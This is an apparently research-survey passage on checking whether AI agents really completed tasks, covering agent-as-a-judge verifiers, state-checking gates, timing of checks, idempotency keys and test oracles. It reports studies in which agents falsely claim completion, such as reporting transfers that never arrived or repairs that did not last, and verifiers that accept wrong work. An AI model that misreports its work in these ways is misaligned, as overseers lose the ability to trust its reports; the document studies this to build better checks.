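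A program can check that a record's fields are filled in and agree with one another. Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 records, and an existing format check rejected only the 51 that were missing a required section. His additional checks caught the rest, but he had also designed the defects. He also examined 25 real statements from a public EU database in which online platforms give reasons for restricting content. A language model graded the statements and he reviewed the grades. None of the statements named a route for challenging the decision. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

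In the most informative test, Brandes deliberately falsified a record. Human annotators had disagreed about a label, and a reviewer had decided between them. Brandes changed the dissenting vote to agreement and described the decision as unanimous, and the record passed every check. Someone could detect the changes only by comparing the record with the annotation platform's own log, which the reviewer did not write.

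## The view that a second agent should investigate and decide

The other checks depend on a written post-condition, a short certificate for the claim, or records chosen in advance to settle it. Most requests come with none of these. "Audit my subscriptions" and "prepare a morning brief", two requests from the tests in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, are typical. A competent colleague could still check the work. For the subscription audit, she would work out what the request requires, open the bank statement, compare it with the agent's list and point out what is missing. People who hold this view want to give that job to a second agent with its own tools.

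A second agent can use every kind of evidence that the other views rely on. It can write a post-condition, query a database, run a test or compare two logs, and if the first check is inconclusive, it can try another. This gives it an advantage over a judge that only reads. One part of the tests in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* used 49 planted writes that failed silently, meaning the transcript showed an action but the state never changed. Two judges that received the full transcript flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. The paper's own verifier, which compares the transcript with the final state, caught all 49 and raised no false alarms.

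The main objection is that this approach relies on a model's judgement at every step, from working out the requirements to deciding that the evidence is good enough. StateAct's finish gate was a second agent of this kind, and it passed 89% of failed desktop tasks. Designers therefore look for ways to use the model's judgement without letting it accept a claim on its own.

### From judging to investigating

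Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. They had three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, attempt 55 small AI-development tasks. The tasks had 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a given resolution in a given folder. Three experts first judged every requirement separately, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the requirements. They then discussed their judgments until they agreed. The judging and discussion took 86.5 hours altogether.

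The agent judge mapped the project's files, located the relevant ones, read them and decided whether each requirement was met. It agreed with the experts' consensus on 84 to 92% of requirements, depending on the coding agent and whether the judge could also read the record of the run. An ordinary language-model judge agreed on 60 to 84%. The agent judge took about two hours and cost $31.

Most of the gain came from showing the model the right file. When judging one coding agent's work, the model alone agreed with the experts 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% when the model had a map of the project, to 82% when it could also read the files, and to 90% when it could also locate the relevant file. Zhuge and colleagues left out a memory of earlier judgements because it made the judge worse, as one mistake led to others.

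A judge that agrees with experts on single requirements can still make bad decisions about whole tasks. The experts found one task on which GPT-Pilot, one of the coding agents, had met every requirement, while the judge found three. If the judge had decided which work to accept, it would have wrongly accepted at least two of those three. These numbers are small, but the problem is general, because a judge checking a task with seven requirements has seven chances to be wrong.

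A judge with tools can also do worse than one without. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tested the 2024 design on personal-assistant tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The design reached an F1 score of 0.52 at finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's final response. Zhuge and colleagues had built the judge for code, and its methods are presumably poorly suited to calendars and bank accounts.

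The term has since broadened. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe an ordinary judge as a function that takes the work and some supplied context and returns a verdict. An agent judge instead repeats a cycle:

```
a_t ~ π(· | s_t)             choose a check, given the findings so far
o_t = Ω(a_t)                 carry it out
s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)   add the result to the findings
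ŷ = g(s_T)                   after T checks, decide
```

At least one check must obtain evidence, test a specific point or reconsider a judgement in light of another check. Asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't meet this requirement. A panel of models that debate a transcript qualifies even if none of them opens the database, so the term covers some judges that look at nothing outside the text.

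You et al. found no uniform advantage for agent judges. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to questions in fields such as mathematics and coding, the best agent judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge 67.7%, while four other agent judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. But a judge comparing two fixed answers has little to investigate, so *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a fairer test. It has 155 tasks on which the judge can interact with the environment, and a simple agent judge consistently beat a judge that only read.

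### How Agent-as-a-Verifier divides the work

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* splits the investigation among six roles. Each role is a separate model call with no memory of the others' conversations. An ordinary program issues the verdict. The system receives the request, the recorded tool calls, the agent's final answer, the delivered files and, if one exists, a snapshot from before the run.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to remove the duplicate rows from `customers.csv` without losing any customers, and the agent reports that it has removed 40 duplicates. The verifier would check this claim as follows:

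1. An extractor rewrites the run as a graph of claims before any check has run. Every recorded tool call becomes a claim about what happened, tied to the record by a digest. The extractor adds the assertions that the agent's argument depends on, such as "the script compares whole rows", and a final claim that the job is done. Arrows show which claims rely on which.
2. A compiler turns each claim into required checks. For the final claim, it sees only the request and basic information about the starting state. It sees neither the agent's account nor the finished file, so the agent can't shrink the goal to "the script ran without errors". The compiler marks each check as a "must" or a "should", and states whether the recorded tool calls are good enough evidence or only the delivered state will do.
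3. A critic attacks the checks in both directions. If the compiler has written only "no two rows are identical", the critic can point out that an empty file would pass, so the compiler adds that every distinct row of the original must still be there. If the compiler has also demanded the original order, the critic can describe a correct file that is sorted by name, and the compiler drops the demand. The critic had up to four rounds in the experiments. If an attack still stands after the last one, the claim stays unverified.
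4. For each check, one role proposes a procedure and a second runs it. A third reviews whether the procedure was adequate and whether the second role followed it, and can order a limited number of reruns.
5. The program combines the results by fixed rules.

Those rules give the models less power than the list suggests. Recorded tool calls can neither confirm nor refute a condition on the delivered state, so a transcript line that reads "960 unique rows" is not evidence about the file. A refutation needs conclusive evidence, such as a customer who is actually missing.

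The program also treats the agent's argument separately from its result. An intermediate claim is only as strong as the weakest claim it relies on. This rule does not apply to the final claim, because an agent can give a bad argument for a correct file.

The designers call the collected claims, checks and evidence a certificate, but it is weaker than a pair of factors or an odd cycle because a reader can rerun the checks but must still decide whether they were the right ones.

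### One claim and five verdicts

After the critic's attacks, the shop's request has two required conditions: no two rows are identical, and every distinct row of the original is still present. The verdict depends on what the checks find:

| What the checks find | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A program compares the delivered file with the original, and both conditions hold | Verified |
| The original is gone, but the agent's script survives, and reading it indicates that it deletes only repeated rows | Supported |
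| The original and the script are both gone. The file has no duplicates, but nothing can show whether a customer is missing | Partial |
| The comparison crashes, or the only evidence is a line in the transcript | Unverified |
| The comparison finds a customer in the original who is missing from the delivered file | Refuted |

To mark a claim "supported", the verifier must list the assumptions a sceptic would have to accept. Here, one assumption is that the agent ran this script on this file and did not change the result afterwards. The verifier may use this weaker evidence only after showing that no stronger check is possible, and the reviewer has to agree.

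If the compiler had kept the original-order requirement as a "should", a sorted file with no other faults would be marked partial. The program treats a broken "should" like a check that nobody could carry out, so the break prevents full verification but doesn't refute the claim.

An acceptance gate would presumably accept verified claims, reject refuted ones and leave claims in the other three categories undecided. When the stakes are low, it might also accept a supported claim whose assumptions look safe.

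### What the verifier achieved

The designers first used these verdicts to choose between finished runs. They took the 445 Terminal-Bench runs that Kwok and colleagues had released, five for each of 89 tasks, and replayed each run's commands to reconstruct its final state. The choice could matter only on the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed runs. The verifier ranked a successful run first on 30 of them. Kwok and colleagues' method of scoring transcripts did so on 24 with the same model, GPT-5.6-luna.

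The gap of six tasks probably overstates the advantage of investigating. The probabilities behind GPT-5.6-luna's scores aren't available, so the transcript scorer ran without the method's distinctive averaging. The full method, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader, gets about 28 of the 36, judging by its published result on the same runs. The scoring rule also helps the verifier, because a task counts as a success if any of the runs tied for first place is good, and ties are more likely with five verdicts than with fine-grained scores. The paper describes the tie-break in two ways, once as the number of broken "should" conditions and once as the share of required checks that passed.

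The results are more impressive when the verifier works alongside the agent. The agent submits claims as it works, and the verifier returns any refutation with its counterexample. The tests covered mathematics problems from FrontierMath, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and CyberGym, where the agent must find an input that crashes a vulnerable program. On two of these three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without a verdict on its final claim was sent back to work up to three times.

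| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Gained and lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 and 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 and 6 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 and 3 |

One FrontierMath problem shows how a counterexample can help. The agent first reached the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. That answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small for an ordinary numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted it by algebra, and the agent then corrected it.

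The agent attempted each task only once with the verifier and once without it, so some of the changes are luck. Across the three benchmarks, it solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If each of these changes were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand, so the verifier very likely helped. Whether it helped more than other uses of the same computing power is much less clear. Runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and the designers did not test an agent that spent the extra effort on its own work. CyberGym is a partial exception because both versions had a limit of two hours per task, but the verifier still used computing power in addition to the agent's.

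The time a check takes also matters when it is used as a gate. Checking one finished Terminal-Bench run takes tens of minutes, while a standard coding agent produces one in about three minutes. The tests counted solved tasks and well-chosen runs, so they don't give a false acceptance rate for the verdicts.

### The six misses

The verifier failed to rank a successful run first on 6 of the 36 tasks. Its designers traced these failures to three causes, each accounting for two.

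On two tasks, the verifier passed a failed run because it took its reference answer from something the agent had produced. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to recover a damaged database. The verifier checked the recovered data against the agent's own repaired database, so any mistake in the repair also became part of the standard. This is the same error as taking the expected refund amount from the agent. The rule that evidence must come from the delivered state didn't prevent the error, because the agent had made that state.

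On two other tasks, the verifier read one clause of the task too literally and so refuted the only successful run. For instance, a video-processing task named three code libraries the program could use. A correct program also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python, and the verifier counted this as a violation.

On the remaining two tasks, the verifier could not carry out the decisive check. One task required the agent to outline cells in images, and checking the result required an image model that the verifier's sandbox couldn't run. Every run came out as unverified, and the tie-break selected a bad one.

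These misses are not equally serious for a gate. The first two would be false acceptances and the next two false rejections. The last two count as misses only because the test required a choice, when the right verdict would be "undecided".

The designers reran selected tasks with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, in every role, which fixed some of these errors. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity and deliver the fifth. The original model had verified a wrong answer by relying on the agent's own ranking. The stronger model claimed only what it could observe and returned "partial". But both models accepted the circular check of the database and refuted the program that imported `sys`.

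Other verifiers often read requirements too literally as well. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, the verifier disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 requirements, and in 48 of those cases it had read the requirement more strictly than they did. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed. These results are encouraging about a second agent's ability to investigate, since the verifier nearly always found the right facts, but they give less reason to hope that a second agent can replace a clear statement of what the work should achieve.

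### How often an investigating agent is right

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates needed to use a verifier as a gate, in this case for agents that operate phones and desktop computers. The verifier explores the device before listing the requirements to check. For example, it finds where an app stores notes before deciding how to check that the agent saved one. It then either inspects the screen or reads files or databases. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met.

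The researchers compared it with a model that judged the recorded run in one call and with a checking program that a model had written for each task. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, as did the agents under test. The percentages in the middle columns are false acceptance rates:

| Environment | Single-call judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Left undecided by VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
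| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

The generated programs did badly on scientific software partly because the model wrote them without first looking at the application, so they could query the wrong place. VeriCUA is cautious, so it passed only 60% of the successful ScienceBoard runs and 71% of the successful OSWorld runs, and refused the others or left them undecided. Even so, about a fifth of the OSWorld runs it passed had failed.

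VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agent's false reports that it had finished. Sun and colleagues count a requirement as met after one confirmation from stored data but require two separate refutations to reject it, so an airline would probably want a stricter setting.

These figures are far better than StateAct's, probably in part because StateAct's gate checked longer tasks and often had to redo the agent's work to find the expected values.

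A second agent also doesn't have to be slow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, added a critic to seven coding models. The critic starts afresh and can run its own checks in the agent's sandbox, but cannot change the work. The agent then revises its work based on the critic's findings. On Terminal-Bench, the models' average success rate rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the critic, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the original cost. On the code-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it rose by 3.9 to 6.6 points at almost no extra cost.

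Asking the first agent to check again was less effective. When the harness rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to continue, success on Terminal-Bench rose by 2.1 to 6.0 points, and the cost rose to at least 1.6 times the original. The benefit of a fresh critic therefore seems to come from more than extra effort, although the critic also used a different model from the agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the critic should work only from the task or follow up the agent's claims too. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* takes a firm position on this question. Working from the task alone scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher in three of four comparisons and 2.2 points lower in the fourth. The choice therefore made little difference in ordinary coding work, though keeping the agent's account out of the requirements may still be wise when an agent has reason to mislead.

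## Is one look at the state enough?

Most of the gates described so far check the state once, as StateAct's finish gate does when the agent reports. A single check takes little work, and it is enough if the effect has already happened and nothing is about to undo it. Both conditions usually hold for a file on the agent's own disk.

One look at the state is less safe when the agent works through a service that finishes the job later. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Michał Orzechowski, Renata Słota and Jacek Kitowski argue that a gate for such services should check whether the required state appeared by a deadline, and that a checker has to keep monitoring the state until then. Their results support part of this argument. Monitoring until the deadline helps with effects that arrive late, but does little about effects that don't last and doesn't make it safe to repeat a call that may still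 take effect.

### Why an accepted call proves little

Many services keep copies of their data on several machines. A write goes to one copy and then spreads to the others. Engineers call a service eventually consistent if all the copies end up with the last value written once the writes stop. The guarantee has no time limit, and a reader may get the old value until the copies agree.

Suppose the airline keeps its refunds table in two data centres. The agent's refund reaches one at noon, and two seconds later the checker reads the other and finds nothing. If the gate treats the missing record as proof of failure, it rejects a true claim.

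The service can also reply before the data is updated, as it does in Deal Engine's refund queue. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a service that carries out only part of a compound request and may still return a success code.

### Watching until a deadline

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* describes a contract for each task, such as copying a file to site B and confirming that it arrived. The contract has five elements: a condition on the state of the service, a start time, a deadline, the party responsible for meeting the condition (here the agent), and a policy for what to do if the agent fails to meet it. An operator fills these in from a template before the agent sees the task.

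A separate program then reads the service every 3 seconds until the deadline, which was 30 seconds after the start in the experiments. The agent never sees the readings. The program gives one of three verdicts:

- **Fulfilled:** at least one reading by the deadline met the condition.
- **Violated:** the program could read the state, but no reading met the condition in time.
- **NotDetermined:** the program got too few usable readings to decide.

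If the file arrives after 34 seconds, the verdict on that attempt stays Violated. The gate can still accept the work after a later check, but the record still includes the first attempt's missed deadline.

The researchers tested this on a live installation of Onedata, which joins independently run storage sites into one eventually consistent service. They used seven models: two versions each of GLM and Claude, and one each of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Each model did each task eight times, for 56 runs per set.

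In the placement task, the agent had to copy a file to a named site, and the file's size there had to match the original. In the deletion task, it had to remove a file everywhere, so that the path was gone and no site still held any of its bytes. In another set of placement runs, the researchers delayed transfers to the target site by 35 seconds, so no copy could arrive in time, although calls succeeded and the service appeared healthy.

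### Five acceptance rules on the same runs

The researchers recorded runs without a gate, then worked out which runs each of five rules would have accepted. A run is "good" here if its verdict was Fulfilled and "bad" if it was Violated.

| The rule accepts a run if | Bad placements accepted (of 23) | Good placements not accepted (of 33) | Bad deletions accepted (of 16) | Bad delayed placements accepted (of 56) |
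|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent reports completion | 21 | 9 | 12 | 37 |
| no call failed and no health alarm went off | 14 | 1 | 11 | 47 |
| a judge model that reads the transcript agrees | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| the state is right when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| the state is right at some reading by the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are there by construction, because the deadline rule determines which runs count as good or bad. The other rows measure how far each rule departs from the deadline rule, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the deadline rule is right.

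Monitoring did worst on the delayed placements, where it accepted 47 of 56 runs because there was nothing for it to detect. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was too strict, unlike Advani's judges, which were too easily swayed by confident language. It almost never accepted a bad run, but it also did not accept most of the good placements or any of the 40 good deletions, so a gate that uses it would be safe but nearly useless.

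For placement, a single look at the state did almost as well as watching. The one error was a bad run in which the look showed the right state. A run is good if at least one reading by the deadline succeeds, so that look must have come after the deadline or between two readings. The file was probably there, but late. In 19 of the 23 bad placements, the file never arrived because the agent had requested no transfer or had sent it to the wrong place, so a look at any time would have shown the failure.

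A single look accepted 9 of the 16 bad deletion runs. This seems to be the strongest evidence against relying on one look, but the errors presumably came from looks taken after the deadline or looks that checked only part of the condition. For example, a look might have confirmed that the path was gone while a site still held some of the bytes. If both rules tested the same condition, a look before the deadline could hardly pass when about ten readings had failed. If the looks were incomplete, the problem would be what the checker read rather than how often it read.

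The choice of moment matters more than the table suggests. Rescoring the runs at other deadlines shows when the 37 copies that eventually arrived had done so:

| Seconds after the start | Copies that had arrived (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 25 | 24 |
| 30 | 33 |
| 35 | 35 |
| 40 | 36 |

A checker that looked once after 10 seconds would have refused all 33 good placements. A checker that looked when the agent reported refused none, presumably because the successful agents took long enough to finish. If an agent reported as soon as it submitted the transfer, a checker that looked only once could refuse many true claims.

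### What the agents had read

Of the 21 agents that falsely reported a placement, 20 had looked at something first. Six found nothing, four read the wrong total, and five took the successful submission of the transfer job as arrival, while the target still held zero bytes. Another five reported a copy that arrived after the deadline, so a later deadline would have made at most five of the 21 reports true. The rescoring at other deadlines counts only four late arrivals, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

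The researchers also tried giving agents the contract itself. They added a few sentences to the prompt with the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and instructed the agents to keep checking until the copy arrived or time ran out. Compared with a fresh set of ordinary runs on the same day, bad placements fell from 23 to 8 of 56, and transfers to the wrong target fell from 10 to none. But the agents reported six of the eight bad placements as complete, so a gate would still have been needed.

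### Letting the verdict decide

In new runs, the agent's report went out only after a Fulfilled verdict. After a Violated verdict, a program looked for the cause. If the agent had made no valid transfer request, the system called it again with the correct target. If the agent had made one in time, the system waited and checked again. When the evidence was unclear, the system escalated the case and checked once more. It allowed at most three rounds and about two minutes.

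The gate admitted 109 of 112 placements and left the other three unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109, which puts the contradiction rate below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. The gate also admitted all 50 deletions that the researchers could include, and later readings contradicted none of them. These later readings tested the same condition as the gate, so a file with the right size and the wrong contents would have passed both times.

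Only 27 of the 56 placements without the added delay passed at the first attempt. The other 29 needed recovery. Of these, 16 passed after the system called the agent again, and 13 passed after it only looked at the state again. If the system had always waited, it would have completed at most 40 of the 56, because waiting can't produce a transfer that nobody requested. Always calling the agent again would have been unnecessary in 13 cases.

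For the two Claude models, whose costs the researchers could measure directly, the gate added 5 to 17% to model spending, including the repeated attempts. The checking program itself needed only about a third of one processor core to watch 100 tasks at once.

These are good results for a simple design, but they come from one storage service, two kinds of task and one kind of delay.

### Effects that don't last

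A rule that needs only one good reading out of several tests whether the effect appeared at some point. If a copied file appeared after 12 seconds and vanished after 20, the verdict would still be Fulfilled. When the effect comes and goes, this rule is more lenient than a single reading, because each extra reading is another chance to find the effect present.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this. Their benchmark has 20 tasks in which agents repair faulty business software while simulated users keep sending requests. For a stress test, they altered one task so that a process outside the agent's reach broke the database again about once a second. No repair could last, and the agent had to state whether the fault was resolved.

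In 11 of 17 stress-test runs, the agent reported that its repair had worked. Each of these agents based its report on a test write that had succeeded just before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, all 17 runs ended with a working repair and a correct report.

The benchmark's own checks rejected all 11 reports. After the agent stops, they measure error rates, response times and completed requests for 180 seconds of fresh traffic, so one successful write isn't enough to pass. The stress test is small and artificial. It uses a single agent configuration and a fault that an agent has little reason to expect. But the ordinary tasks show the same weakness. In the 3,000 runs of the main experiment, Fu and colleagues counted 782 failures in which the repair was in place when the agent declared it finished but didn't survive a restart or the next occurrence of the fault's trigger.

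Besides waiting, the benchmark therefore restarts the affected service or sets off the trigger again, then checks that the repair is still there. This seems better than watching for longer, because a setting that a restart would erase can look fine for months. An airline can't restart its payment system to test one refund, but it could read the record again after the next overnight settlement.

A check this demanding can still pass good work. A scripted correct repair passed all 20 tasks, and an agent that did nothing failed all of them, although each had only one run per task. Choosing how long to watch is harder. In 340 runs, the agent made every necessary change and failed only because the service hadn't recovered. In some, a backlog of requests was still clearing, and a longer watch might have shown a full recovery. In most, the service never returned to normal during the three-minute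 watch, and the checker couldn't distinguish a slow recovery from a failed one.

### When a call may still take effect

A misleading check of the state does the most damage when the agent acts on it. Suppose a refund request times out and the checker then finds no refund. The service may never have received the request, the request may still be in a queue, or the refund may have gone through but not yet appear in the records.

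Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that looking alone can't resolve this. The argument compares two possible worlds:

1. In one world, the service never received the request. The agent can complete the task only by sending it again. Suppose it does so 60 seconds after the timeout.
2. In the other world, the request is in the queue and will take effect after 90 seconds. Until then, every reading is the same as in the world where the request was lost.
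3. An agent that decides on the basis of its readings must act the same way in both worlds, so it sends the request again after 60 seconds. In the second world, the customer gets two refunds.

Waiting longer doesn't rescue the agent, because a request could always be delayed a little longer. The way out is a guarantee from the service. If no request can take effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout, and a completed refund becomes visible within λ seconds, then the checker can safely look at

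```
t = t₀ + Δ + λ
```

where t₀ is the time of the timeout. With Δ at 90 seconds and λ at 120, this is three and a half minutes later. If both limits hold, one look at that moment is enough to decide whether to send the request again.

Agents rarely manage this without help. Li ran 25,930 trials in simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar work. Frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action by mistake in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited as long as the documented visibility lag, but they counted from the error message, and the lag starts only when the request takes effect. Agents reported completion in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

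Being able to check the state could even make duplicate writes more common. Frontier models duplicated 13% of the writes they could not check, compared with about 30% of those they could check but not safely repeat. When they could not check, they usually asked a simulated human operator. That operator always knew the truth, so asking would probably help less in a real company.

The remedy that worked best was an idempotency key, a request identifier like those in Praxa. The service carries out each key at most once, so repeating the request does no harm even if the original is still in the queue. Li compared keys with several waiting times. The percentages are the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once:

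| Policy after a timeout | All requests take effect after 90 seconds | Delays vary from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average minutes per run with varying delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the agent | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Look immediately before sending again | 38% | 36% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then look | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then look | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
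| Wait 1 hour, then look | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Accept keys on every write and attach them automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* recommends looking at the state immediately before a retry when a service has no keys, and predicts that only a small window for duplicates will remain. Here, that look made practically no difference. The window is small when requests finish quickly, but these results show that it can cover most cases when they don't. Waiting works very well if the delay is short and known. The varying delays are Li's own assumption, so the 67% and 84% are illustrations rather than estimates for any real service.

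A key prevents duplicates only if the agent reuses it when resending the request. In 432 cases where an agent resent a late request with its original key, there were no duplicates, but both agents that made up a new key caused one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that the label on a spare key can affect whether a model reuses the valid one. Given both keys, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the spare was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always reused the valid key. It is probably safer for the harness to assign the key than to let the model choose.

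*RetryBench* also scores whether a retry was justified, separately from its outcome. A gate should do the same where possible, because an agent that repeats a payment blindly and gets lucky leaves the same final state as one that had good reason to repeat it.

### Certifying completion while requests are pending

Even a correct state may not be safe to accept. The refunds table can show exactly one refund while a second request is still in the queue. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for this situation.

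One system keeps a list of every state the evidence allows. After a timeout, the list for a refund might contain "never ran", "completed but not visible" and "still in the queue". Each reading removes the states it contradicts. The system permits an action only if it would cause no new violation in any remaining state, however unlikely that state is. It certifies completion only if the goal holds in every remaining state and would still hold as each pending request takes effect. If nobody can say when a pending request will take effect, the system does not certify completion.

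The test used 37 invented situations, such as a delayed query, an expired key or a partly completed batch. The system certified 28 of them as complete, while the goal had been met by the deadline in 30. In one of the two extra cases, the effect had occurred but the service offered no way to query it. In the other, the effect had occurred after the permission for it had expired, so the system was right to withhold the certificate. Fixed rules also certified 28 and needed far less computation than the researchers' planner. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the standard for certifying completion, not from the planner.

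Two small language models often failed in these situations. Zhu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash the same evidence and let them propose the next action. The models reached a certified completion in 9 of 58 runs on their own and in 30 of 58 with advice from the planner. Without advice, they also falsely claimed completion 218 times, often several times in one run, and the system certified none of these claims.

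All the services in this test were synthetic, and the system received a complete list of what could happen after each call, including the possible delays. No airline has such a list for its payment provider. If the list leaves out what happened, the system may certify a refund that doesn't exist or permit a second payment.

### What would settle the question for other services

The most useful evidence would come from the services. If a payment provider documented how long an accepted refund can stay pending and how soon a completed one becomes visible, an airline could work out when one look is enough. Li notes that few services document how long a request can stay pending, and recommends that tool designers publish this limit along with a way to check the status of every write.

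Without such limits, the airline could measure the delays itself, but ordinary measurements are a poor guide to rare delays. If none of 1,000 test refunds took longer than five minutes, the true share of slower refunds could still be as high as 0.3%. An airline that issues 10,000 refunds a month could have up to 30 slow ones, which are the most likely to time out and lead an agent to try again.

A fair comparison of the acceptance rules would also need a reference that doesn't depend on any of them. Researchers could keep an independent record of every effect, as Li's simulator does, and read the state again a day later, when all pending requests should have finished. They could then compare checking once at the time of the report, checking once after a fixed wait, watching until the first good reading, and requiring the state to hold for some minutes. Every rule would have to check the same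 condition, so that differences in what the checker reads aren't mistaken for effects of timing. The runs should include both effects that arrive late and effects that are later undone, because the Onedata experiment tested only delays and the *Incident-Arena* stress test only a returning fault.

The results would probably differ between services. For a database that shows every completed write immediately and has nothing queued, a single look may be as good as any other rule. For refunds, how long to wait before retrying matters at least as much as the acceptance rule. A provider that accepts idempotency keys would remove most of the risk that a retry issues a second refund, before the checker looks at anything.

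## Does the checked condition match what was asked?

A gate can read the right database at the right moment and still accept the wrong work, because it tests a written condition that may not match what the customer asked for in ordinary words. Many people who build gates believe that a written condition can capture the important part of most requests. For a refund, that part is the reservation, the amount and the card. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved conjectures stated in Lean, takes a similar position on mathematics, arguing that formal statements make verification "definitive (an accepted proof is a proof)".

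Sceptics reply that programs test written conditions reliably, so most of the remaining errors will come from differences between the condition and the request. Evidence from software and mathematics mostly supports this view, although better-written conditions would have prevented many of the errors.

### The oracle problem

Software testers have worked on this difficulty for decades. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that identifies leap years. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. To judge that output, the oracle has to get the rule from somewhere. Most of the oracle problem is finding a source that can settle what the correct behaviour is.

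In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) measure a real oracle's soundness and completeness, in the same senses as a gate's, against the "ground truth", an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. This ideal is mostly theoretical, since nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They conclude that when specifications and automatic methods cannot provide an oracle, the last source is a person, who may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

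There may not even be a single ground truth. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, just as the airline and its customer may disagree about when a refund is complete.

A condition can fail to match a request in three ways:

| Mismatch | Condition for "refund R1" | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
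| Too weak | The refunds table has a row for R1 | A refund of $6.86 passes |
| Too strict | Exactly one row, for 686.00 | A correct refund fails if the airline records the fare and the taxes in separate rows |
| About the wrong thing | R1 has the status "cancelled" | A cancellation without a refund passes, and a refund without a cancellation fails |

Weak conditions cause false acceptances and strict ones cause false rejections. A condition about the wrong thing can cause both.

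### An eigenvector that passed nine tests

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a good example of a weak check in Terminal-Bench. The task asks for a program that finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, and its eigenvector, for matrices up to 10 × 10. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a vector v that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Av = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. The program must be faster than NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, and Av must equal λv within a small tolerance.

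One agent wrote a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices with rows (a, b) and (c, d). It solves a quadratic equation for λ and, if b isn't zero, returns the vector (b, λ − a). This is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one that breaks it:

```
A = | −5.4 × 10²³   −5.4 × 10²³ |
    | −0.53          0.93        |
```

1. The true λ differs from a by less than 1. Near a, the numbers that the computer can store are about 67 million apart, so the computed λ is exactly equal to a.
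2. λ − a is therefore 0, and the program returns (b, 0), rescaled to (−1, 0).
3. Av is then (5.4 × 10²³, 0.53), but λv is (5.4 × 10²³, 0). The second entries differ, so the result breaks the task's printed condition.

The condition wasn't impossible to meet. NumPy gets this matrix right, and so does the alternative formula (λ − d, c).

The agent still got full marks on the benchmark. The benchmark's two correctness tests both reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so they tested the same matrix for each size from 2 to 10, nine matrices in all. The speed test generated another 100 matrices for each size but discarded the answers. The random entries were also all roughly ordinary in size, so a matrix containing both 10²³ and 0.53 would practically never come up.

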